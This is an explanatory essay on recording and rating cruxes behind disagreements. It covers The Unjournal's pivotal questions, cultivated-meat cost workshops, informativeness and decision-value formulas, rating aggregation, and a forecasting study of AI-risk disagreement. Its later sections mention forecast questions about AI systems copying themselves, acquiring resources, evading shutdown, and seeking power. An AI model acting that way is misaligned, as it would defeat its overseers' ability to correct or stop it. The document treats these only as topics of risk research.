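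The same study asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but did not make clear whether this includes cases where people choose to follow AI advisers that serve them faithfully. Some of its arguments also covered only extinction, which omits much of what worries people who think AI might ruin the future but leave humans alive.

The easiest way to keep a question faithful to the holder's crux is to keep their original words beside it and ask them whether a "yes" would change their mind.

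### Turning an organisation's uncertainty into a question

The Unjournal, which compiled the table of forum posts, also does this kind of rewriting with the organisations that would use the answers. *Pivotal questions* describes its procedure. The Unjournal first asks funders and charities which open questions most affect their decisions. To save them effort, staff can suggest questions from an organisation's own writings. Staff rank the suggestions, reword the chosen question with the organisation, publish it for comment and, where possible, put it on a forecasting site. The organisation records its initial beliefs about the question. The Unjournal then picks two to five relevant papers, commissions experts to evaluate them with the question in mind, and commissions a synthesis that gives an overall answer and settles the forecasts.

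The Unjournal's *Why "operationalizable questions"?* insists on measurable questions partly to avoid the "42 trap". In Douglas Adams's novel, a computer announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Measurable questions also make it possible to check whether the research changed anyone's beliefs.

One of the project's examples resembles C1. A funder might support groups that promote democracy because democracies may cope better with global catastrophes. The Unjournal proposes asking, as a "tractable proxy", by what percentage democracy reduces deaths in a natural disaster on the scale of a magnitude 7 earthquake. Researchers can study this because large earthquakes are fairly common. But most of the world can still send help after an earthquake, which might not be true after a global catastrophe. The funder would need to say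 how much the result would change its view, as the trustee did with the historians.

Animal Charity Evaluators asked how far plant-based products replace animal products. The Unjournal narrowed this to how the number of factory-farmed animals would change if plant-based Impossible Burgers became 1% cheaper. Quality also matters to shoppers, but The Unjournal chose price because supermarket data rarely include good measures of quality. A charity that mainly wanted to know whether better taste would win people over would learn little from the answer.

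The project is also limited to fields where such data exist, mainly economics and other quantitative social science. Technical AI safety and the measurement of animal sentience mostly fall outside it.

### What the project had produced by May 2026

The Unjournal's *Is Cultured Meat Commercially Viable?* reports that The Unjournal talked to a range of organisations, sketched 19 possible questions and chose four for a pilot. Two came from the charitable funder Founders Pledge and concern how to measure well-being. The other two concern plant-based substitutes and the cost of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The Unjournal notes in its log that progress was slower than planned, partly because a PhD student who was going to help had to change their commitment. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Workshops* lists a workshop on well-being held on 16 March 2026, with a transcript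 available, and one on plant-based substitutes that was still in early planning that spring.

The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) describes a workshop on cultivated meat held on 8 May with 24 participants. The workshop's main question was what a kilogram of cultured chicken cell biomass would cost to produce, on average, in 2036. One published analysis projected about $13 and another $37 to $51 (converted from prices per pound). The participants' estimates that appear in the summary varied even more. Two anonymous participants said $1 and $5. Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, said $25, his colleague Claire Bomkamp said $60, and Stefano Lattanzi, who runs an Italian producer, said $100.

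The summary lists four cruxes behind these differences. The two biological ones are whether gene-edited cells that don't need costly growth factors will be ready for commercial use by 2030–2033, and whether cheap protein digests can replace purified amino acids in the cells' food. The other two are what it would take to finance dedicated factories, and whether even the pessimistic analyses are too optimistic about real production. Only the crux about gene-edited cells has a date, so the other three would need more work before they could serve as entries.

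The question's wording may also have shifted. An earlier version of the main question, which The Unjournal posted for forecasters, asked about the cost per edible kilogram of meat, but the workshop asked about cell biomass. Lattanzi attributed his $100 figure partly to scaffolding, the structure on which cells grow into something like a cut of meat. Scaffolding is arguably part of the cost of meat, not of cells, so part of his disagreement with the others may be about what the question covers.

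More importantly, the cost in 2036 may not be a crux for the funding decision at all. The participant who expected $1 thought that cultivated meat would not beat animal welfare campaigns in the short term. Lattanzi, who gave the highest cost estimate, thought cultivated meat would probably be the best investment if production scaled up. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but neither participant's view of the funding follows from their cost estimate alone. An entry that named the conclusion and gave credences for both answers would have shown this before the workshop.

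As of 11 May, The Unjournal had a precise question, individual estimates with reasons and a list of cruxes. The combined estimates, the expert evaluations and the synthesis were still to come.

### Beliefs that no date will settle

Suppose another trustee says that her vote depends on whether it is good to create additional happy people. If it isn't, the enormous future population in C2 gives her much less reason to favour A. No report in 2028 will settle this, but she can still record the claim, the conclusion, the direction and her credences.

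Instead of a date, she can write down what would change her mind. A common difficulty for her view is explaining why future misery counts against creating a person, as most people think it does, while future happiness doesn't count in favour. She might write that her credence would drop to 40% if she found no satisfactory explanation. Anyone who has an explanation can then send it to her, and she can note when she read it and whether her credence changed.

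Forecasts of opinion are another partial substitute. The Unjournal asks forecasters to predict experts' median belief about whether $100,000 spent on developing plant-based burgers would help animals more than the same sum spent on campaigns on behalf of chickens. A survey of experts can show whether the forecast was right, but the experts can be wrong as a group, and on purely moral questions it is unclear who the experts are. The result is useful mainly to people who would change their minds if well-informed colleagues did.

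Separating values from facts also helps. A related question in The Unjournal's *Is cultured meat development a good investment from an animal welfare POV?* asks respondents to compare two donations by whichever measure of welfare they choose. Two people could agree on every fact about both donations and still give opposite answers, so the entry has to record which measure each person used.

### Why the reasons belong with the numbers

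Critics have long complained that crowd forecasting publishes probabilities but loses most of the reasoning behind them. Tournaments reward accuracy across dozens of questions, so a forecaster gains little from spending an extra day explaining one answer. Readers learn that a group of capable people said 3%, but they can't check the facts, find the weak step in the reasoning or reuse the method.

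The cultivated meat workshop shows how published reasons can help locate a disagreement. Swartz ($25) and Bomkamp ($60) gave different numbers, but in the comments The Unjournal published with them, both expect protein digests to replace only some of the purified ingredients in the cells' food. Without those comments, a reader might have attributed the gap to the cells' food, which was one of the main disputes. Bomkamp says she is less certain about capital costs, so they are probably a better place to look for the disagreement.

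The reasons behind estimates also affect how to combine them. Suppose three historians start at 50% on C1 and each arrive at 70%. If all three relied on the same book, 70% is a sensible combined figure. If each relied on independent evidence, their odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 343 to 27, or about 93%. Nobody can tell which figure is right if the entries just say "70%".

An entry should give the main facts with their sources, the argument from those facts to the credence, and any calculation that someone else could rerun. Nobody has a track record of forecasting what institutions will be like in 2300, so readers have little except the reasons to go on. Numbers alone are often enough in other cases. People use weather forecasts without reading the meteorology, and weather forecasters build up a track record within weeks. A sudden change in a group's forecast is also worth noticing, even before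 anyone explains it.

Not everyone can share their reasons, though. The workshop held its session on industry experience off the record so that producers could speak candidly about real costs, and the public summary gives only broad themes. An author in this position can at least note in the entry that they are relying on private information, so that readers don't take the missing reasons to mean the belief is a guess.

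### Splitting, merging and retiring entries

An entry that joins two claims can hide a disagreement. Suppose two trustees each give 30% to "institutions last for centuries and we know how to improve them". One thinks the first part is 90% likely and the second 33%, while the other thinks the reverse. If the parts are independent, each trustee's estimates multiply to about 30% (0.90 × 0.33), so their ratings match even though they disagree about both parts.

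The usual remedy for a conjunctive entry, one that joins several conditions, is to split it. McCaslin and colleagues did this with one expert's prompt, which combined AI developers ignoring people concerned about extinction with a lack of progress on alignment. But they also suspect that most of the very best questions are conjunctive. Of the 25 alignment questions in their comparison, ten combined themes in a new way, eight of them with "and". Two weak signals can together make a strong one, and an expert who combines them tells forecasters which signals interact. An editor who splits an entry should therefore note that the holder's conclusion depended on both parts, and record what the holder would think if only one were true.

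Merging prompts has a similar risk. The same study had two prompts about cheap, widely available technology for making extremely dangerous pathogens, and the team dropped one as too similar to the other. That saves time in a forecasting survey. In a shared collection, a duplicate would make one belief count twice, so the editor can merge the wording but should keep each person's conclusion, credences and reasons, since people may hold the same belief for different purposes.

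Each rating should be kept with the wording that people rated and the date they rated it. The surviving pathogen question went into the first quick survey unfinished, with placeholders instead of numbers. One superforecaster's answers gave it 43% of the maximum possible informativeness, and only 1.2% after the team reworded it. The new wording may explain the drop, but the same person's score for the question about exclusion from ordinary life rose from 1.8% to 25% between the surveys, although its wording hadn't changed. A reader who has both versions and their dates can see that rewording may not fully explain the drop.

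Editors should retire an entry when its own criteria have settled it, not because of related news. For example, Believer Meats, the company behind the optimistic cost analysis of cultivated meat, closed in December 2025. The closure does not by itself refute the analysis, because, as The Unjournal points out, companies also fail through poor timing, poor management or lack of funds. Editors should add the closure to the entry as evidence and leave the question open.

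Someone also has to do this checking, and each entry needs the date of its last review. The Unjournal's website for its table of forum cruxes rebuilds automatically every Monday and Thursday, but the table is edited by hand, so a row can be a year out of date even when the site looks current.

Old versions also show how well people knew their own cruxes. The trustee predicts in her entry that her credence in C1 will fall from 60% to 45% if the historians answer "no" in 2028. It might instead fall only to 58%, because by then she thinks that eighteenth-century institutions have little to do with modern ones. If she had overwritten her original entry, no one could see that the question mattered much less to her than she had expected.

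## How to rate how much a crux matters

A collection with several hundred entries needs ratings because nobody has time to look into all of them. Votes are the easiest ratings to collect. If an entry includes credences and conditional forecasts, as the trustee's entry on C1 does, an editor can also calculate how much the answer would change the trustee's view, reduce a disagreement, or improve her choice. These measures can rank the same cruxes in very different orders.

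### Votes and 0 to 10 scales

An upvote can mean that a reader agrees with an entry, finds it interesting, thinks it well written or likes its author. The EA Forum and LessWrong let readers cast one vote on a comment's quality and another on whether they agree with it. Neither vote shows whether the reader's own conclusion depends on the claim. A trustee might upvote a clearly written entry on C2 (a populous future) and agree with it, but choose project A whether or not C2 is true.

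Votes also depend on how famous a question's writer is. When McCaslin and colleagues selected popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, they limited the number by well-known writers, because those questions seemed to owe most of their popularity to the writers' followings. On Manifold Markets, the AI question with the most traders had 1,023, while the leading question by someone who wasn't a public figure had 355. One was about films made by AI and the other about chess, and the traders may simply have been interested in those subjects. Both questions scored 0.00% for informativeness about extinction.

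A scale from 0 to 10 works better if the collection defines the number, for example as the answer to "how far would the answer to this question move your conclusion?" But the rater still has to combine in her head how likely each answer is and how far it would move her. Raters also can't express large ratios on an eleven-point scale unless they all agree that each step stands for, say, a doubling. In the conditional trees study, the top question scored about 300 times as high as the lowest interview question.

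Some people also rate everything between 6 and 9, while others use the whole scale. Converting each rating to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that rater's own average, partly corrects for this. McCaslin and colleagues did this as a check, partly because each of their experts rated only a random three or six of the 13 questions, so a question could score well just because its raters were generous. One question, about heavy investment in AI with little attention to safety, ranked second among the experts by average score but eighth by average z-score. However, z-scores give every rater the same average, so someone who thinks the whole list is trivial looks the same as someone who thinks it is all vital.

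Votes and scales are still useful for a first sift, and for asking whether an entry is clear or duplicates another.

### How far the answer would move someone

McCaslin and colleagues measure informativeness with a formula that needs only credences and conditional forecasts. The symbol ¬c means the answer to the crux is "no".

Informativeness = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

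P(c) and P(¬c) are the chances of each answer. Each KL term measures how far that answer would move the person's credence about the ultimate question U. Multiplying each term by the chance of its answer and adding the results gives the movement she should expect before she knows the answer.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy. The teaching notes *information theory workshop 3* describe it informally as a measure of the discrepancy between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new credence p from an old credence q is

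KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Informativeness is how much a forecaster expects her logarithmic score on U to improve if she learns the answer to the crux. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a forecast of 100% that comes true scores 0, and lower probabilities give more negative scores. If p is the right probability, KL(p ‖ q) is how much her score improves on average when she forecasts p instead of q. Informativeness is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

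The most she could learn is the answer to U itself. In that case P(c) equals P(U), and her credence goes to 100% or 0%. The formula then reduces to

−P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U)),

which is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues divide informativeness by this maximum, and the percentages quoted earlier from their study are all shares of this kind.

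They adopted the share because people who are nearly certain can't expect their credence to change much. Someone who puts U at one in a million must think she has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever learning something that raises it to 0.1%, since otherwise her credence should already be higher. Even the best possible crux would therefore score very low for her in nats.

To give a sense of scale, Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe two illustrative forecasters, one worried about an AI catastrophe and one sceptical. For the worried forecaster, a "yes" would be reassuring and lower her credence from 25% to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. She gives "yes" a 20% chance. Her numbers are consistent, since 0.20 × 0.062 + 0.80 × 0.297 = 0.25. The two divergences are

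KL(6.2% ‖ 25%) = 0.062 × ln(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × ln(0.938/0.75) = 0.1234

KL(29.7% ‖ 25%) = 0.297 × ln(0.297/0.25) + 0.703 × ln(0.703/0.75) = 0.0057.

Informativeness is therefore 0.20 × 0.1234 + 0.80 × 0.0057 = 0.0292 nats. The entropy of a 25% credence is 0.5623, so the crux offers 5.2% of the maximum. The same steps for the sceptic give 9.5%:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in U now | 25% | 1% |
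| Chance of a "yes" | 20% | 20% |
| Credence after "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence after "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Informativeness | 0.0292 nats | 0.0053 nats |
| Maximum (entropy of U) | 0.5623 nats | 0.0560 nats |
| Share of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The worried forecaster expects to learn over five times as much as the sceptic in nats, but the sceptic expects to remove nearly twice as large a share of her own uncertainty. Both measures give the same order when one person ranks her own cruxes for the same question, so the choice between them matters only for comparisons between people. Nats give more influence to people whose forecasts are near 50%, while the share gives a nearly certain person as much influence as anyone else.

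The formula also gives extra weight to large, unlikely shifts. The worried forecaster's expected movement is about 3.8 percentage points in each direction (0.20 × 18.8 and 0.80 × 4.7), as it has to be if her forecasts are consistent. But the unlikely "yes" contributes 84% of the informativeness.

More familiar cases help put 5% or 10% in perspective. For Ana, who thinks snow would raise the chance of a late train from 15% to 65%, looking out of the window in the morning is worth 11% of the maximum. For the trustee who wrote the entry on C1, learning for certain whether institutions last would be worth 27%. The historians' report would be worth only 1.6%, so confusing the two would throw the rating off by a factor of 17.

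### How much of a disagreement the answer would remove

An answer can move two people a long way and leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination measures the expected change in the gap between them. McCaslin and colleagues start from how much each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. They count both directions, because nobody knows who is right. For credences p and q, adding the two KL terms gives a simple expression:

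Disagreement = (p − q) × (ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))).

Two people's disagreement is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. Value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the average disagreement that would remain after the crux is answered, weighted by how likely each answer is. The two people may also disagree about those likelihoods, so McCaslin and colleagues compromise by using the geometric mean of their odds.

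Suppose Ana's friend Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that the train will be late, while Ana thinks there is a 20% chance. He gives snow a 50% chance, and she gives it 10%. If it snows, he puts the chance of a late train at 75% and she puts it at 65%. If it doesn't snow, he puts it at 25% and she puts it at 15%.

1. Their disagreement now is (0.50 − 0.20) × (0 + 1.386) = 0.416.
2. If it snows, they will be at 75% and 65%, and their disagreement will be 0.048.
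3. If it doesn't, they will be at 25% and 15%, and it will be 0.064.
4. Ana's odds of snow are 1 to 9 and Ben's are 1 to 1. The geometric mean is 1 to 3, or a 25% chance.
5. The expected disagreement is 0.25 × 0.048 + 0.75 × 0.064 = 0.060.

The value of discrimination is 0.416 − 0.060 = 0.356, or 86% of the original disagreement. Snow is close to a perfect double crux for them, since they nearly agree about what it would mean and differ mainly about whether it will fall. Real cruxes can resolve much less of a disagreement. The best one that Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues found for people who disagreed about AI risk would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points.

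The value of discrimination can also be negative. For example, the trustee is 60% confident in C1 and thinks B is the better project with probability 80% if institutions last and 20% if they don't. A colleague is also 60% confident in C1 but thinks lasting institutions mostly preserve their founders' mistakes, so his figures are 30% and 70%. Overall, she now gives B a 56% chance of being the better project and he gives it 46%, a gap of ten points. Learning whether C1 is true would widen the gap to fifty points either way. Their disagreement would rise from 0.04 to 1.12, so the value of discrimination is about −1.08. The question is very informative for both of them, and answering it would reveal a disagreement that isn't apparent from their present credences.

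Something similar happened in the conditional trees study with the question of whether no aligned general AI will exist by 2070. On average, a "yes" would raise the worried experts' probability of extinction by half and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a "yes" to mean that general AI of any kind probably hadn't arrived. If so, the two groups were imagining different futures, and it might help more to split the entry into separate questions than to answer it.

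Low informativeness can also hide a disagreement about how likely the crux is. Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues are exploring "counterpart credences", which measure how far one side would expect to move if the other side were right about the chance of each answer. Ana's expected movement is 0.055 nats using her own 10% chance of snow, but 0.243 nats using Ben's 50%, so she should care a good deal about whether Ben has seen a better weather forecast. The researchers also suggest looking for "red and green flags", which are very unlikely events that would move one side a lot. A collection sorted only by informativeness would rank many of these near the bottom.

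### Decision value

Informativeness leaves out what anyone will do with the answer. Decision analysts measure that separately, and confusingly they use the name "value of information" for it, which is the Forecasting Research Institute's name for informativeness. Jackson (2024), in *voi for Value of Information calculation*, presents their methods as a way to estimate how much a particular piece of extra information is likely to be worth to someone making a decision. In the case of a fund choosing between A and B, the decision value of a crux is

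P(c) × (value of the better project if c) + P(¬c) × (value of the better project if ¬c) − (value of the better project now).

Suppose another trustee has less faith in institutions than the one who wrote the entry. She scores the good that each project would do in arbitrary units. On average she expects 10 from project A (less risk of extinction) and 8.8 from project B (better institutions), so she would pick A if she had to choose today.

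| Crux | Her credence | If true | If false | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: institutions last | 30% | B is worth 20 | B is worth 4 | 3 |
| C3: extinction risk is above 5% | 40% | A is worth 16 | A is worth 6 | 1.68 |
| C2: the future is populous | 50% | Both are worth 1.5 times as much | Both are worth half as much | 0 |

If she learns that C1 is true, she will switch to B and get 20. If she learns that it is false, she will stay with A and get 10. The average is 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 10 = 13, which is 3 more than she would get by choosing A today.

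With C3, she stays with A and gets 16 if the risk is high. If it is low, A is worth only 6, so she switches to B and gets 8.8. The average is 0.40 × 16 + 0.60 × 8.8 = 11.68, an improvement of 1.68.

Depending on the answer to C2, the projects are worth either 15 and 13.2 or 5 and 4.4. She chooses A in both cases, so knowing the answer wouldn't improve her decision. She would still learn more about the stakes from C2 than from anything else. With the other cruxes left at their averages, C2 would settle whether her chosen project is worth more than 10. If that were the ultimate question, C2's informativeness would be 100% of the maximum and its decision value would be 0.

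Each figure covers one crux, with the others held at their averages. The figures can't be added together, because learning the answer to one crux may change how much the answer to another is worth. The example also ignores that a high risk of extinction would make it less likely that anyone will inherit B's institutions.

The zero for C2 depends on the assumption that a populous future multiplies the value of both projects equally. Suppose instead that B is worth 17.6 in a populous future and nothing otherwise, which still averages 8.8, while A is worth 15 or 5 as before. She would then switch to B on learning that C2 is true, and knowing whether C2 is true would be worth 0.50 × 17.6 + 0.50 × 5 − 10 = 1.3. So when someone dismisses a crux as irrelevant to a choice, it is worth asking whether it affects all the options in the same proportion.

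Decision value also changes when the options do. If a third project that was certain to be worth 20 became available, C1 would lose all its decision value, because B could never beat that project. An old decision value can therefore be wrong even when every credence in the entry is up to date.

Most research gives evidence about a crux without settling it. The software listing *chjackson/voi* has separate measures for "partial perfect information", which is learning one uncertain quantity exactly, and "sample information", which is learning the result of a study. For this trustee, B is worth 4 + 16p on average, where p is her credence in C1, so B overtakes A only when p passes 37.5%. Suppose the historians' report has an even chance of raising her credence from 30% to 40% or lowering it to 20%. After a rise she would choose B, worth 10.4, and after a fall she would choose A, worth 10, for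 an average of 10.2. The report would therefore be worth 0.2, compared with 3 for certainty about C1. If the rise were only to 37%, she would choose A either way, so the report would be worth nothing to her decision even though it gave some evidence about C1.

Decision value is the better measure when someone has a definite choice to make. But it requires a number for how good each outcome would be, and trustees who agree on every probability can still disagree about those numbers. Readers interested in the same ultimate question can compare informativeness without settling what they value. Neither measure includes the time and money needed to find the answer.

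### Combining several people's ratings

A group's credences need to be combined differently from its ratings. The choice of average matters most when the probabilities are small. If one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, which depends almost entirely on the second person's estimate. The alternative, used above for Ana and Ben, is the geometric mean of odds. It is calculated by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds, taking the nth root for n people, and converting the result back to a probability. Here it gives about 1%, which is ten times the lower estimate and a tenth of the higher one.

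Another advantage of the geometric mean is that people can update on new evidence before or after combining their odds and get the same result. If the evidence triples everyone's odds, it triples the combined odds too. The weakness of the geometric mean is that one extremely low estimate can overwhelm the rest. Two people at 10% and one at one in a million combine to 0.23%, while the median is 10%. If anyone answers 0%, the combined estimate is 0%. The median protects against a misplaced decimal point, but it also ignores how far the dissenter is from the others, even if she has excellent reasons.

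The median importance rating describes a typical member's view, while the mean can be high because a crux matters enormously to one person. McCaslin and colleagues ranked questions by the superforecasters' median in the quick filtering round and by the mean in the main survey. They also simulated drawing different samples of the same respondents. The scenario in which AI kills more than a million people had the highest mean score, but beat the other questions for 2050 and later in only 67% of the simulated comparisons. The question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI had a much lower mean but won 87% of its comparisons. An editor who wants a question that most of the group would care about should prefer the second one. No single average represents everyone, because for every question in the survey, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

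A collection should calculate each person's score first and then average the scores, as McCaslin and colleagues do. C1 would be informative for both the trustee and the colleague who draw opposite lessons from it, scoring 27% and 11% of the maximum. If an editor averaged their forecasts first, the average would be 51% now, 55% if institutions last and 45% if they don't. C1 would then score only 0.7%, because the two people's changes nearly cancel out. The collection should also keep the individual scores, so that readers can see whether a middling average combines a group of high scores with a group of low ones.

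### Bridging-based ratings

If one camp supplies most of the raters, its favourites will top any simple average. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users add context to posts, deals with a similar problem. Users rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful, and the system favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. This approach is known as bridging. At the core of the published algorithm is a model that predicts each rating:

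Predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the overall average and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. f(rater) is the rater's position on a line running from one camp to the other, and f(note) is the note's slant along the same line. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's final score is i(note), which measures how helpful people find the note after the model has accounted for their camp.

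The algorithm infers the positions from the ratings alone, by choosing the values that best predict them. It also penalises large values, more heavily for the i terms than for the f terms, so the model attributes a note's popularity to camp wherever a difference in camp can explain it. A note therefore needs support from both sides to score well.

In a small example, nine raters belong to one camp, at +1 on the line, and three to the other, at −1. All nine in the larger camp approve of entry X, and all three in the smaller camp reject it. Six of the nine and two of the three approve of entry Y. X has the higher average approval, 75% to Y's 67%. If we ignore the penalties and differences in generosity, and include μ in each entry's score, the model gives X a score of 0.50 and a slant of 0.50, which predicts ratings of 1 from the larger camp and 0 from the smaller one. It gives Y a score of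 0.67 and no slant, so Y ranks above X.

The meaning of a crux's score depends on what the raters were asked. If the question is "do you agree with this claim?", bridging will favour claims that everyone accepts, which are the least likely to be double cruxes. Bridging is much better suited to the question "Is this entry clear and fair to people who reject it?" "Would the answer change your conclusion?" could also work, because people on opposite sides can both say yes while disagreeing about the answer. But bridging would then give a low score to any belief that matters a great deal to only one camp. For example, the question about aligned AI in 2070 would rank low because the superforecasters expected to learn little from it, even though it was the most informative question for the experts. It would be safer to show the bridging score next to each camp's average.

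The model also needs plenty of ratings. With eight raters and 13 entries, it has to estimate 43 numbers (two for each rater, two for each entry and the overall average) from at most 104 ratings. And one line between two camps may poorly describe a field with four or five positions. When an editor already knows who belongs to which camp, comparing the camps directly is simpler. In the conditional trees study, for example, both groups rated 13 of the same questions, and three of these came in the top half for each group. Those three were about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, and heavy AI investment with little attention to safety.

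### How reliable the numbers are

All these calculations start from numbers that are hard to estimate. Rare events are especially difficult because there is little experience to draw on. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to forecasting this year's American election from the results of contests before 1804, though he doesn't think this is a reason not to try. Long horizons add to the difficulty, since most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years.

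Small changes in low probabilities can also have large effects on a rating. The superforecaster whose forecasts gave the exclusion scenario 25% of the maximum score put the chance of extinction after such an event at 10%. With a forecast of 5% instead, the score would have been about 10% of the maximum, and the average for all eight forecasters would have fallen from 3.55% to about 1.6%. It is doubtful that anyone can tell 5% from 10% when imagining an event they think has a one in 200 chance of happening.

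Conditional forecasts at least have to meet a simple arithmetical test. P(c) × P(U|c) can't be greater than P(U), because it is the chance that both things happen. Someone who gives extinction 0.1%, a warning sign 5%, and extinction after the warning sign 10% has implied that both will happen with probability 0.5%, which is five times her figure for extinction alone. The survey software in the conditional trees study checked for this and prompted people to revise. The same arithmetic provides the missing forecast for a "no":

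P(U|¬c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / P(¬c).

A collection can therefore ask for three numbers instead of four, although a contributor should check that she believes the fourth. Numbers that pass the test are consistent, but they may still be bad forecasts.

Haste is another source of error. The superforecasters rated most of the main survey's questions twice, first in the one-minute filtering round and then at greater length two months later. For questions resolving by 2030, the two sets of informativeness scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Every respondent in the filtering round gave a zero to a question about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slower round. News may have changed some minds between rounds, and the team had reworded a few questions, but these changes seem unlikely to explain such a large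 difference.

The later questions had a much higher correlation, 0.99, but a few large scores alone can produce a figure like that. The scenario with a million deaths scored between 6% and 7% both times because of one respondent. Among the questions that scored below 1%, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4. One-minute ratings may therefore identify a belief that somebody feels strongly about, but they are a poor way to rank the rest.

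Eight people are also too few to rank the questions reliably. After McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. Even the difference between the experts' averages of 14.71% for the question about aligned AI and 0.25% for one about failing institutions, with six respondents each, had a p-value of 0.638. Sorting entries by such averages to two decimal places would suggest more precision than the averages have.

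Even with broad bands of "below 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%" and "above 1%", four of the seven 2030 questions that the superforecasters rated twice would have changed band between the rounds. One of those rounds was very hasty, so the comparison can't show how well two careful ratings by the same person would agree. An editor could find out by asking contributors to rate a few entries again after several months, without showing them their earlier answers.

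## What happens when people who disagree work through their cruxes

Researchers who rate their own cruxes have to guess how the answers would change their views. Talking to someone who disagrees is a more direct test, since that person may already have evidence about the crux. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute commit to describing each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

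### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers replied that the two sides had barely engaged with each other, or that nobody in the tournament could make the case for AI risk well.

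For the follow-up, the Institute chose people who seemed likely to engage. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to forecast above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved experts for this group.

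The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff produced some 250 ideas for cruxes. Staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and participants spent about an hour on each of four final questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

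| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

News events contributed to even this small convergence. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the political response as their reason. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The study also had no comparison group of people who spent eight weeks reading the news without arguing, so it can't show how much the arguments contributed. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December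 2025.

### Understanding was not the main obstacle

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four hypotheses about why the disagreement persists. One was that the two sides had not engaged enough or did not understand each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, saying that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why controlling advanced AI looks technically difficult and why competition might make developers careless.

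The researchers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, which seems about right. Someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But participants were paid to engage for eight weeks, far longer than people spend on most disagreements, and the sceptics still ended roughly where they began.

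### What the participants could learn by 2030

Another hypothesis was that the groups disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 should bring them closer together. The best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

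The estimate that this crux would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 comes from one pair of participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Credence if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Credence if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

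A "yes" would leave the two about 30.3 points apart, and a "no" about 19.2. The geometric mean of their odds gives "yes" a 22.17% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The published figure of 21.48 is a little lower, and matches the result of applying the 5.35% reduction in the logarithmic measure of disagreement to the gap in percentage points. By either calculation, the best shared crux would remove about one point.

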